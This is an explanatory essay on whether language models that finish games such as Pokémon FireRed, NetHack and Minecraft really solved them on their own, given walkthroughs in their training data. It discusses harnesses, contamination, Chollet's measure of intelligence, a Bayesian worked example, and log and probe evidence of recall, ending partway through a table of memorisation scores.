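# Does having read the walkthrough undermine the claim that a language model beat a game on its own?

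## What does it mean to say that a language model beat a game on its own?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Current models can also process images and operate software, and since early 2025 developers and many hobbyists have had them play commercial video games from start to finish. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that its new model, Claude Fable 5, "beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness". *Pokémon FireRed* is a role-playing game in which the player crosses the fictional region of Kanto, catching and training creatures and defeating eight gym leaders on the way to a championship. According to Anthropic, the model worked from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra game data. Earlier Claude models had struggled with Pokémon even with more help.

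FireRed is a 2004 remake, as Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* points out, and players have written about it online for two decades. Much of that writing consists of walkthroughs, which are written guides that give the steps for finishing a game. (The word can also cover wikis and strategy guides, which do much the same job.) A model that learned from web text has almost certainly learned from some of these. Even without a map on the screen, the model may well have known the game's layout before it started playing, so it is fair to ask what "on its own" means in that case.

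The same question hangs over a whole series of results. The best-known completion claims of 2025 and 2026 are these:

- *Pokémon Blue*: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 May 2025, according to Google's own report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).
- *Pokémon Red*: OpenAI's o3 and then GPT-5, 2025, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.
- *Pokémon Red*: Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026.
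- *Pokémon FireRed*: Claude Fable 5, June 2026.
- *Portal*, a first-person puzzle game: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.
- *NetHack*, a notoriously hard dungeon game: GPT-6 Astra, 21 September 2026, according to Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*.
- *Minecraft*: a team of four Gemini 4 Argon agents, October 2026, according to Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*.

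### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs other software to play a game. This software, called the harness, shows the model the game and carries out its moves. It may also add memory, maps, tools or hints.

Anthropic has not published the harness from its FireRed run, but Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, built one to match the company's description and released the code and logs. It is about 800 lines of Python, which is close to the minimum for a harness. Each turn, it takes a screenshot from an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, and sends it to the model with the model's own notes and a question about what to do next. The model briefly writes what it sees and what it intends to do, then requests a sequence of button presses, usually one to five. The harness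 passes these to the emulator, waits until the picture stops changing, and takes the next screenshot. In Hu's run, Fable 5 took 1,785 turns to win the first gym badge, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped at 2,000 turns and estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands.

Memory is awkward to provide because, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains, the interface between the harness and the model is stateless, so the model has no access to earlier turns unless the harness sends them again. The amount the model can take in at once, called its context window, is also limited, and screenshots fill it quickly. Hu's harness therefore keeps twenty turns of history, asks the model for a summary, and discards the rest, including images. The model also has a page of notes, which it can rewrite at any time and which the harness sends back every turn. Early in the run, the character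 bumped into a ledge. After some probing, the model found the gap and noted that ledges can be crossed only downwards. The note remained through dozens of summaries, and Hu reports no further trouble with ledges.

Notes can also ruin a run. In an earlier attempt on Hu's harness, a small model wrote down that every direction of movement failed, then kept following that note despite what the screen showed for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on it. Anthropic reports a milder case from its own Pokémon runs, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files of notes after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten orderly files and three badges. Keeping track of a long game is part of playing it, and a guide doesn't help much with that.

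Instead of seeing pictures and pressing buttons, the Minecraft agents acted by writing short JavaScript programs and read back text about their position, health and inventory. In the Portal run, the game paused while the model generated its next action. These differences make the claims on the list hard to compare. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) complain in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the Pokémon efforts of 2025 used different games, harnesses and criteria, so nobody could tell how much of a success was due to the model.

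### How a walkthrough gets into a model

Developers assemble training text largely by collecting web pages in bulk, so a Pokémon guide can be included without anyone choosing it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve its predictions. A fact that appears on hundreds of pages in different wordings helps with prediction many times, so the model tends to retain it. After training, the model no longer has the pages, but it retains some of their content. Memorisation is the storage of specific content from the training text in a model's weights, so that the model can reproduce it or act on it without being shown it again.

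There is plenty of information about Pokémon for a model to store. Karten and colleagues mention move types, damage formulas and competitive players' rankings. Hu calls Kanto one of the most thoroughly documented regions in video game history. Hu adds that a developer could in principle have trained a model on FireRed deliberately, but has no evidence that Anthropic did.

What a model retains from its training text varies a good deal. At one extreme, it memorises a guide and can continue it word for word when given the opening. That matters for copyright but not much for play, since playing a game doesn't require reproducing the guide's sentences.

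Recalled facts matter far more than recited text. In FireRed, the player has to collect a parcel from a shop in Viridian City and deliver it to Professor Oak before the story moves on. A model can recall that fact without being able to recite any page that contains it, and in Hu's run the model mentioned the parcel in its notes 141 turns before receiving it.

A model also picks up general know-how about a genre from reading about many games. It learns, for example, that shops sell healing items, that a locked door usually means there is a key somewhere else, and that talking to everyone is useful. It can use this know-how in a game it has never read about, much as an experienced human player would. Know-how is sometimes hard to distinguish from facts about a specific game. For example, "the rival picks the creature that beats yours" could be a fact about one game or a habit of the series.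 But only recalled facts can replace the work of solving a particular game.

Researchers who build tests call this problem contamination. It occurs when a model's training data includes a test's content or solutions, which makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of ability. If the test is finishing FireRed, a FireRed walkthrough in the training data is contamination because it contains the solutions.

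How much the walkthrough helps is a separate question. Karten and colleagues argue that turning stored knowledge into a long series of decisions, with part of the situation hidden, is fundamentally different from the recognition and retrieval tasks where contamination usually inflates scores. An anonymous hobbyist's *Research Notes* (2025) on running three models through the start of Pokémon Red supports their argument. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 all had the knowledge that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, yet all three often mistook a bespectacled assistant in the laboratory for him and lost hundreds of actions. But those models could barely make out the screen. A remembered route is more useful to a player that can see where it is, so the better vision of a model like Fable 5 may also have made what it had read more useful.

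### Where help can come from

A model can get help with a game from four places: its weights, the prompt, the harness, and outside sources during play (a live search or a person).

The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives, and it can give the model a lot of help. *Research Notes* used a prompt saying that buildings have their doors at the bottom, so the models didn't try to walk in from every side. A line recommending "depth-first search" in mazes (follow one path to its end before trying the next) got Claude most of the way through a forest, though it lost confidence just short of the exit. A prompt can also be used to limit help. Hu instructed the model, in capitals, not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games, but concluded from the logs that this had not worked.

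Help from the harness is often harder to notice, because it reaches the model as part of the game. The *Research Notes* harness painted impassable squares red and passable ones cyan, gave the name of the current location from the game's memory, and got hints from a second model when the first seemed stuck. According to The Decoder, Gemini could hand difficult routes and boulder puzzles to specialised helper agents in the Pokémon Blue run. People use the term "vision-only" loosely, so it doesn't always rule out this kind of help. Hu examined nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that only one showed the model nothing but screenshots.

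Most people who ask whether somebody cheated are thinking of help during play. A developer may step in when the model gets stuck, or the model may look up the answer. Kenny acknowledges that the NetHack run was open book, meaning the model could consult reference material as it played.

Faldor and colleagues describe the Minecraft run in enough detail to take it through all four. No person made or suggested a move during its 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents had web search, but none of the programs they ran in the game made a network request, and they never mentioned a web source in their chat. This is decent but indirect evidence that they looked nothing up, since an agent could have searched outside its game programs. The prompt set the goal, defeating a boss called the Ender Dragon, and contained no strategy. The harness gave them a standard library for controlling a character, with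 a pathfinding add-on, so they did not have to work out how to walk around a hill, but they did have to decide what to do and in what order.

That leaves the weights, where the record of the run is much less useful. The agents escaped the dragon's dimension by deliberately jumping into the void, because a player who dies wakes up in bed in the ordinary world. Human players use the same shortcut, so the agents may have remembered it, or they may have thought of it themselves. But if their weights contained the fact that crystals on the surrounding pillars heal the dragon, the agents were slow to use it. No agent pointed it out until about eight hours after the portal to the dragon opened, though it is among the first things any guide to the fight explains.

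### Autonomous runs and unaided discovery

People tend to use "on its own" for two different achievements. One is an autonomous run, in which no person chooses moves or gives advice while the model plays. The other is unaided discovery, in which the model works out the game's rules, goals and solutions by playing, without having read them anywhere beforehand.

A model can finish a game without help during play and still not have worked out the solution itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a small adventure game called *Heron Gate*, a gate opens only when the player lays a fish in front of a stone heron two villages away. Two models play the game with screenshots and a page for notes. Nobody sends either of them a message, and both finish. The first model's training text included a forum post with the answer. It goes straight to the harbour, buys a fish, takes it to the heron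 and gets through the gate on turn 60. The second model's training text had nothing about the game. It pushes at the gate, tries a key, reads a sign on the quay about a hungry bird, offers the heron bread and then fish, and gets through on turn 900.

Both runs are autonomous, and their last scenes would look the same on video, but only the second model discovered how to open the gate. The first still had to read the shop's menu, pay for the fish and find its way across two villages, even if a forum post had told it what to do.

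The second model also had help from its reading, which presumably included the fact that herons eat fish. That does not count against it, because unaided discovery concerns what is specific to the game, and a player with no prior knowledge could not start. Hu similarly points out that a model that strictly obeyed the instruction to ignore memorised knowledge could not even recognise a dialogue box.

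A model can also work something out by itself during a run that isn't autonomous. If a spectator had typed on turn 400 that the second model should stop walking into the same wall, its run would no longer have been autonomous, but the model would still have worked out the fish by itself.

Anthropic's sentence about FireRed concerns the harness, and Hu, who looked for flaws in it, accepts that it is true of the harness. Anthropic did not say that Fable 5 had never read about Kanto. Readers tend to assume that, and it is much harder to check. Anyone with complete logs can establish whether a person interfered with a run, but establishing that a model had not read the solution requires knowing what was in its training text, which the companies that make the leading models do not publish.

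## Which claims does prior reading of a guide weaken?

One reason readers assume so much about these runs is that "the model solved the game" can mean at least four things:

- The model reached the end.
- Nobody helped it during the run.
- It worked the game out for itself.
- It would do as well on a game it had never read about.

Having memorised a walkthrough does not weaken the claim that a model reached the end of a game, and sometimes that is the only claim that matters. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues against reading much into high scores, but he accepts that a score is enough when the task itself is the goal. For example, a studio that wants a model to play through its game every night and look for bugs has no reason to mind if the model learned the route from a fan site.

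The claim that nobody helped also holds, since reading done in training is not help during the run. That fits the ordinary sense of "autonomous", which the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* also adopts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a stricter sense in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, where they write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. Their example is a dung beetle fetching a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A model that followed a remembered route through Kanto whatever the screen showed would similarly lack autonomy. Russell and Norvig want an agent that can learn enough to correct what it started with. They don't require it to start with no knowledge, since it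 would then have to act at random.

Prior reading mainly weakens the claim that the model worked the game out for itself, because a player who already has the answer to a puzzle can't discover it. How much it weakens the claim depends on the game. Portal has the same test chambers for every player, so a walkthrough can contain a complete solution to each one. NetHack generates its dungeon at random, as *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) explains, so a guide can give rules and tactics but not the route. FireRed is in between, because its map is fixed but the wild creatures that appear in the grass vary. A model could recall the way to every gym and still have to work out how to reach the next one with half its team unable to fight and no medicine left.

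A model may also reason its way through a puzzle without using the solution, even if that solution was in its training text. Unless somebody can establish whether it did, the claim that the model discovered the solution itself is unproven, though it could still be true.

The claim about games the model has never read about is a prediction, and prior reading can't make it false either. A model that has memorised every Pokémon guide on the web may also be excellent at games that nobody has written about. But its win at Pokémon is no longer good evidence of that, because the guides are another possible explanation. Anyone who uses games to test reasoning cares most about this claim, and most of the disagreement about prior reading is really about it.

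### Why prior reading might count heavily

Chollet argues that a system's skill at a task depends partly on how well it learns and partly on the built-in knowledge and training data its developers gave it. Developers can supply as much of either as they can afford, which lets them "buy" high levels of skill for a system that is poor at learning anything new. A high score alone therefore doesn't show how good the system is at acquiring skills, which is what Chollet thinks intelligence is.

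Chollet turns this into a formula. Leaving out the technical details, it averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is roughly the share of the solution that the system could not have taken from its training material. A memorised walkthrough lowers the score by adding to the prior knowledge in the denominator and by reducing the difficulty in the numerator, since the guide already contains much of the solution. A model that only had to carry out a complete set of remembered instructions would score close to zero, even if it finished the game perfectly.

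In *Heron Gate*, the model that had read the forum post got through the gate far sooner and would easily win on a leaderboard. But only the slower run, by the model that hadn't read the post, gives any evidence of how a model works out the answer to such a puzzle.

Chollet also has an explanation for why people find such wins impressive. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, and the skill is a sign of those abilities. A chess program can acquire the same skill in another way, in which case the skill isn't a sign of wider abilities. Similarly, a child who finishes FireRed without a guide has read signs, explored caves and worked out which attacks beat which opponents. People who watch a model finish the game tend to assume, out of habit, that it did all of this too.

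*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. This seems right, and a FireRed win could still show something else of value, such as the ability to keep track of a plan over tens of thousands of turns. But the win would not become better evidence that the model can beat unfamiliar games, because that depends on how well it acquires new skills, whatever else "intelligence" covers.

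### Why it might count little

People read guides too. NetHack players have a comprehensive wiki and a body of advice they call spoilers. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a test for AI, suggested using these texts to help train programs. According to *MiniHack the Planet*, a human player often needs years to win for the first time, even with the wiki. Few people would credit that win to the wiki instead of the player.

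Using written advice is hard enough that researchers spent years trying to build programs that could do it. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) gave a program the official manual of *Civilization II*, a strategy game about building an empire. At every step, the program ran 500 short simulations to see which moves led to better scores. It also had to learn, from those scores alone, which sentences of the manual applied to its situation. For example, the manual recommends building cities on grassland or plains with a river, and the program had to connect the word "river" with the squares that had one.

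The program won 65.4% of full games against the game's built-in opponent, while the best version without the manual won 31.5%. Reading may not account for all of that difference. In a shorter test, which counted only wins within 100 steps, the program won 53.7% of games with the manual, 26.1% without it, and 40.3% with a version whose words the researchers had shuffled into nonsense. About half of the advantage therefore remained with the shuffled text, presumably because the program that took in text was also a larger network. The manual was most useful at the start. The win rate hardly changed when the researchers took it away after 50 steps, and they point out that the manual's writers had first-time players in mind.

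Later projects used language models to do the reading. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) aimed to reduce the amount of practice that programs need when they learn without instructions. The best program at the Atari game *Skiing* had needed 80 billion frames, or roughly 100 years of continuous play. The paper's system extracted the relevant passages from a game's manual and asked a language model whether a player who wants to win should hit a given object, such as a tree. The player then received a bonus for touching that object if the answer was yes, or a penalty if it was no. This helped four learning programs at *Tennis*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Breakout*. One that had lost at *Tennis* by 23 points lost by only 5 with the manual. In those three games, however, the system took the positions of objects from the game's memory, because connecting words in a manual to shapes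 on a screen was still too difficult.

By 2023, a language model could also play the game itself. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues had GPT-4 read the academic paper that introduced *Crafter*, a small survival game modelled on *Minecraft*, and then play the game. GPT-4 earned a reward of 12.3, where each new achievement is worth about one point, compared with 0.5 without any information from the paper.

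The text alone did not account for GPT-4's score. GPT-4 earned only 2.4 when it had the whole paper but not the fixed series of questions that the researchers used to guide its reasoning, and the older GPT-3.5 earned 3.3 with both. GPT-4 was good at using what it had read but showed little sign of exploring beyond it. It never placed a stone on the ground, an achievement that a program pressing buttons at random reaches easily. The paper hadn't described placing stones as useful, and the model apparently didn't experiment with it.

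Even this experiment has a problem with prior reading. Wu and colleagues treated *Crafter* as new to GPT-4 because the game came out after the model's training data ended. *Mars* (2024) later reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game's rules. GPT-4 may not have read about *Crafter* itself, since the game borrows so much from Minecraft that the model could have guessed many of the answers. Either way, the result shows how hard it is to find a game about which a model knows nothing.

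### Comparing the model with a human who has read the guide

Written advice helps people play unfamiliar games. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, had people play *Frostbite*, which none of them had played before. Those who started with no help averaged 356 points in their first game, while those who had read the original manual averaged 1,848. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, found that advice from an earlier player reduced the median number of attempts people needed at unfamiliar games from 4 to 2.25. A computer model that combined advice with its own experience also learned faster, and wrong advice misled both the people and the model.

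People playing without a guide also bring prior knowledge to the game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked like anything familiar. People then took over 20 minutes to finish it, up from about 2.

No person starts a game without prior knowledge, so it would be unfair to demand that of a model. But a model may depend on a guide to finish the game, while a guide mostly saves a person time. In the *Frostbite* experiment, reading the manual helped people about as much as five minutes of practice, so those who hadn't read it caught up almost at once. Nobody doubts that most people who finish FireRed with a guide could have finished it without one, but it is unclear whether a language model could have.

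The amount of reading differs too. A person might consult one guide and remember the outline, while a model may have trained on every guide, wiki page and forum argument about FireRed that its developer could collect. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* reports a 2021 study in which people played ten small games in chains, each leaving a written message for the next player. Those further down the chain did better and succeeded more efficiently. Their scores were real, but they reflected what the whole chain had learned. A model playing Pokémon comes at the end of a chain of very many people, going back more than two decades.

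A manual also differs from a walkthrough in how much it leaves the player to decide. The Civilization manual gives general advice, and Branavan and colleagues stress that it doesn't describe the right action for every situation, so applying it takes judgement. A walkthrough for a puzzle game may leave very little to decide. A model deserves credit for using either, but less when the text already contains the solution.

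The fairest comparison to a human playing with a guide is a model given a known text during the run, as GPT-4 was given the *Crafter* paper, because everyone can see what help it had. If the model read the guide in training, even its developer may not know which pages it retained. Chollet argues that comparing the intelligence of two systems is fair only if they start with similar prior knowledge, and we currently can't arrange that for a model and a person playing FireRed.

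### How much a win should change one's mind

A worked example with illustrative numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let H be the hypothesis that a certain model can work out unfamiliar games, and suppose an observer gives H a probability of 0.3 before seeing the model play.

The model then finishes a game that has plenty of walkthroughs. A model that can work out unfamiliar games would probably manage this, so the probability of the win if H is true is 0.9. But a model that can't might manage it too, by relying on what it has read, so the probability if H is false is 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

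(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

The observer should be slightly more confident than before. Now suppose that the model had instead finished a game that nobody had written about. That is harder, so even if H is true the probability is only 0.5. If H is false, it is 0.02. The result is

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.15 ÷ 0.164 ≈ 0.91.

The same method works for failures:

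| What the model does | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the documented game | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Finishes the unseen game | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Fails at the documented game | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Fails at the unseen game | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The ratio between the two middle columns measures how strongly each result supports H. A win at the documented game is only one and a half times as likely if H is true as if it is false, while a win at the unseen game is 25 times as likely. Failure at the documented game lowers the probability of H the most, because a model that can't finish a game even after reading the solution is unlikely to do better without it. Early Pokémon runs that got stuck in the first few towns were therefore quite informative, though the later successes are harder to interpret.

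The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.6. Somebody who agrees with Karten and colleagues that a memorised guide is little use in a long game would put it much lower. At 0.1, the documented win would raise H to 0.79, and prior reading would hardly matter. Experiments that measure how much a guide helps during play can help to settle this number, but arguments about the meaning of intelligence can't.

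If the model has read guides to all three games, the second and third documented wins add less evidence for H than the first, because having read the guides could explain all three. The wins would therefore raise the probability of H by less than three independent pieces of evidence would, which is from 0.3 to about 0.59.

### Games that let a player blunder forward

Some wins would be weak evidence even if the model had never read about the game. Pokémon games are hard to lose permanently. A player whose whole team faints returns to the last place of healing and can try again, usually with a stronger team. Badges and victories over gym leaders are permanent. The game also divides the journey into separate battles and routes in a mostly fixed order, so the player doesn't have to plan all of it.

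Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a poor player has a 5% chance of getting past an obstacle on each attempt. The player then has about a 95% chance of getting past it within 60 attempts. In NetHack, by contrast, a character who dies stays dead and the player has to start again. A careful player with a 95% chance of surviving each of 40 dangers would survive all of them only about 13% of the time. Finishing NetHack is therefore stronger evidence of a player's consistency than finishing Pokémon is, whatever either player has read.

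In the worked example, a forgiving game raises the probability of a win when H is false. If a game nobody had written about were so forgiving that the probability of a win was 0.9 when H is true and 0.5 when H is false, finishing it would raise the probability of H only to about 0.44, hardly higher than after finishing the documented game.

A player can get only so far in Pokémon by blundering. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took thousands of steps and got no further than the second town. Repeated attempts help only when each one has a reasonable chance of success. Finishing the game therefore shows some competence, but much less than the game's length suggests.

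Counting steps helps identify a player that blundered through a game, but it also makes a player that remembered the route look skilled, as the two runs of *Heron Gate* illustrate. A new game rules out a remembered route, but a player may still be able to win it by blundering. A test of whether a model can work out games has to address both problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tries to do this by using original games and scoring models on how few actions they need.

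## How can one tell that a model is recalling a game it has read about?

Outsiders can't check what the leading models read in training, so evidence of recall has to come from how the models behave. The log of a run may show that a model knew something before the game revealed it. Researchers can also use a probe, which means questioning the model about the game while it isn't playing. Either method can show that a model knows a game, but it is much harder to show that a model doesn't.

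### What the FireRed logs show

Hu's replication of Anthropic's FireRed run is a good place to look for recall because Hu published the harness, every screenshot the model received and the log of what it wrote. The run, on 13 July 2026, lasted about six and three-quarter hours. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, which happened to be the copy at hand. The harness would stop the run if a message to the model contained anything besides the current screenshot and the model's own notes. The prompt gave some practical advice, such as how to skip the opening film, but no facts about the Pokémon world.

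Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns. Hu was about to publish this as a simple confirmation that the model could play from screenshots, but then read through the logs.

At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur, one of the three creatures a player can start with, the model wrote in its notes that its rival would take Charmander and challenge it to a battle. In the same note, it described the whole parcel errand, naming Viridian City, the shop, "Oak's Parcel" and the Pokédex, the encyclopaedia of creatures that Professor Oak gives in return. The shop clerk didn't hand over the parcel until turn 219, and everything happened as the model had predicted.

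Some of these predictions are much better evidence of recall than others. With Bulbasaur gone, only two creatures were left, so a blind guess about the rival would have been right half the time. A model that remembers the game would be right nearly every time, so the correct prediction is only about twice as likely with recall as without it. But hardly anyone would guess "Oak's Parcel". A model with general knowledge of role-playing games might expect an early errand, but it would have no reason to expect this item from this shop. The name had not yet appeared on the screen, the prompt didn't contain it, and the notes held only what the model had written, so it must have come from the weights.

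Later in the log, at turn 1,725, the model's reasoning identified an opponent as a trainer "from Route 3 in FireRed" and described an attempt to recall his team. This is weaker evidence of recall than the parcel. A model produces text about its own thinking in the same way as it produces any other text, so that text may not match what happened inside the network. The model could write that it was remembering when it was guessing, or use a remembered fact without mentioning it. Hu also received only summaries of the model's reasoning.

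The note about the parcel avoids these problems. The log records the turn on which the model wrote the note, and anyone can check when the game first mentioned the parcel. The note would be equally good evidence even if the model had written on every turn that it was relying only on the screen.

The model also used English names throughout, although the screen was in Chinese. Its notes and reasoning contain "Viridian" 304 times, "Pewter" 210 times and "Pallet Town" 51 times. It could not have got these by translating the screen literally, since the Chinese name for Pallet Town means something like "True New Town". The model had evidently connected the game with English writing about it, but this doesn't show that it remembered a route, because a bilingual list of place names would have been enough.

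The model finished the parcel errand by turn 278 but didn't reach Pewter City, on the far side of a forest maze, until turn 1,381. It spent some of that time on battles and on catching a Pikachu, but it also retested walls and took needless detours. Hu concludes that the model used its memory for the overall route and its vision for the individual steps. This fits the log well, but a log can't show how the model would have done without the memory. To find out, Hu ran the same model on *Pokémon Crystal* and planned a further run on a ROM hack, a fan-made alteration of a game.

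This was a single run, and another might have taken many more or many fewer turns. It covered only the first of eight badges, and Anthropic used a different harness and a different version of the game. These limits matter a lot for the figures on cost and speed, but less for the parcel, since one clear case is enough to establish that Fable 5 knew part of the plot in advance. This run does not show how much Anthropic's full run relied on recall, particularly later in the game.

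A different model showed the same kind of early knowledge in a different harness. In *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3.6-Flash played Pokémon Red. On the first frame, the model set itself the goal of triggering the scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of Pallet Town. It then collected the parcel and carried it back to the laboratory within 100 rounds. There the harness's long-term memory failed, and the model lost track of what it had already done and kept trying to choose another starting creature.

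Comparing how far two models get is a poorer way to detect recall. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both played first-generation Pokémon games on public streams, and Gemini got further. Some people who followed the streams thought Gemini had memorised the whole walkthrough, while Claude didn't know what to do after the third badge. That may be right, but differences between the models' harnesses could also explain why Gemini got further. According to the paper *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini's harness read the type of each map square from the game's memory and labelled it, including the trees that a character can cut down. Claude had to find those trees in the picture, which it did badly.

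### Telling a model not to use its memory

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it has read. Hu's prompt did this with a rule that maps and characters might differ from what the model remembered, and that it should trust only the current screenshot and its own notes.

The parcel note shows that this failed, although the model arguably kept to the rule's wording. It treated its memories as predictions and checked them. For example, it continued with its plan only after seeing on turn 79 that the rival had taken Charmander. The rule also allowed the model to trust its notes, so once it had written a remembered fact there, it could rely on that fact without breaking the rule.

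Hu's explanation is that a model can't switch off recall. Seeing three balls on a table is enough to make it recall what usually happens next in a Pokémon game, and an instruction in the prompt doesn't remove anything from the weights.

Joel Zhang, who developed Gemini's Pokémon Blue runs independently of Google, had somewhat better results with a similar instruction. For the second run, he told Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and the locations of items and creatures. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this "at least partially worked", because the model avoided several false beliefs carried over from other Pokémon games. The instruction may also have made it play worse in a few critical places where correct knowledge would have helped.

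Telling a model not to use its memory of a game can change how it plays. But the evidence from Zhang's second run is mostly that the model made fewer mistakes based on memory. Correct memories are harder to spot because they look like good play, so a developer can't conclude from a sensible run that the model followed the instruction.

### Mistakes that come from another game

The mistakes that Zhang wanted to prevent are some of the best evidence of recall. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way into Saffron City until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original game. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model concluded at several points in Pokémon Blue that it needed the Tea, and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

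Nothing in Pokémon Blue could have suggested looking for Tea, so the search makes sense only if the model had read about the remakes. If it had instead bought a drink and offered it to the guard, it might have remembered the solution or worked it out from the fact that he was thirsty. Teachers catch pupils copying in much the same way, when two of them make the same strange mistake.

Other models have recalled this puzzle correctly. Ashok and colleagues found that GPT-5, when asked about Pokémon Red, could already state that the player can buy Fresh Water on the roof of a department store in Celadon City and give it to the guards. They point out that this connection is fairly arbitrary and that human players have to find it by exploring. Arbitrary facts help detect recall because a model is unlikely to infer them.

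Hu saw another mistake of this kind while running Qwen, a smaller model from Alibaba, on Pokémon Crystal. The model misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where players begin Red and Blue. Crystal begins in a different region with a different professor, and players can't reach Pallet Town until late in the game.

The source of a mistake isn't always clear. *Orak* (2025), a set of tests based on twelve commercial games, describes OpenAI's o3-mini repeatedly walking down the screen in Pokémon Red, apparently because it assumed the exit was there. The paper attributes this to the model's existing knowledge "or intuition". The model may have misremembered this room, or it may have misapplied a sensible general rule, since many rooms in games of this type have their exit at the bottom. The Tea is much clearer evidence because it can be traced to two particular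 games.

The Tea episode also shows that having read about a game can make a model worse at it. The harness contributed by regularly sending the model's goals and summaries back to it. *Gemini 2.5* calls the result "context poisoning": once a false belief is in several of these texts, the model keeps reading it and can take a very long time to drop it. A person who remembered the wrong version of the puzzle would probably try something else after a few failures.

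### Testing what a model has memorised

Logs reveal recall only when a model writes down something it shouldn't know yet. Researchers can use probes to look for that knowledge directly. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), Lanxiang Hu, Mingjia Huo and colleagues tried several probes on the leading models of early 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

They began with pictures from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps from left to right. They took ten frames, shuffled them, and asked six models to put them back in order, 15 times each. A model that had memorised the level should do this well. One of their measures was Kendall's tau:

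(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for a perfect answer and about 0 for a random one. Ten frames make 45 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best with a tau of 0.46, put about 33 of them in the right order. OpenAI's o3 was close behind, while two of the other models scored barely above zero.

The researchers then checked whether models that ordered the frames better also ranked higher for their play. They tended to, with a correlation of 0.71 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the result was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that memorised pictures were not a major factor in the rankings.

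That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could detect only a very strong relationship. The task also may not measure memory at all. Someone who had never seen the level could order many of the frames by noticing that Mario moves to the right and the clock runs down.

A second probe of the same level gives better support for the paper's view. The researchers asked five models to describe the level from memory and compared their descriptions with the one on a fan wiki. o3's description was almost as similar to the wiki's text about the next level (0.749) as to its text about the right one (0.753). If o3 had memorised the wiki page, its description should have been clearly more similar to the text about the right level.

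### The Ace Attorney transcripts

The results were very different for *Ace Attorney*, where the player is a defence lawyer looking for contradictions in witnesses' testimony. Most of the game is text, and fans have put full transcripts online. The researchers asked models to write out the evidence list and the cross-examinations from the first two cases without showing them the game. They then used a program called Sentence-BERT to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are, with 1 as the maximum.

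The real scripts of the two cases had a similarity of 0.599 to each other, simply because both are courtroom scenes from the same game. The versions written by o3 scored 0.863 and 0.904 against the real ones, which is far higher. Here are the totals for seven of the eleven models, with their scores in the game:

| Model | Similarity to the real scripts, both cases added | Game score |
|---|---|---|
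| o3 | 1.767 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.734 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.660 | 6 |
| o1 | 1.651 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.538 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.224 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 1.212 | 1 |

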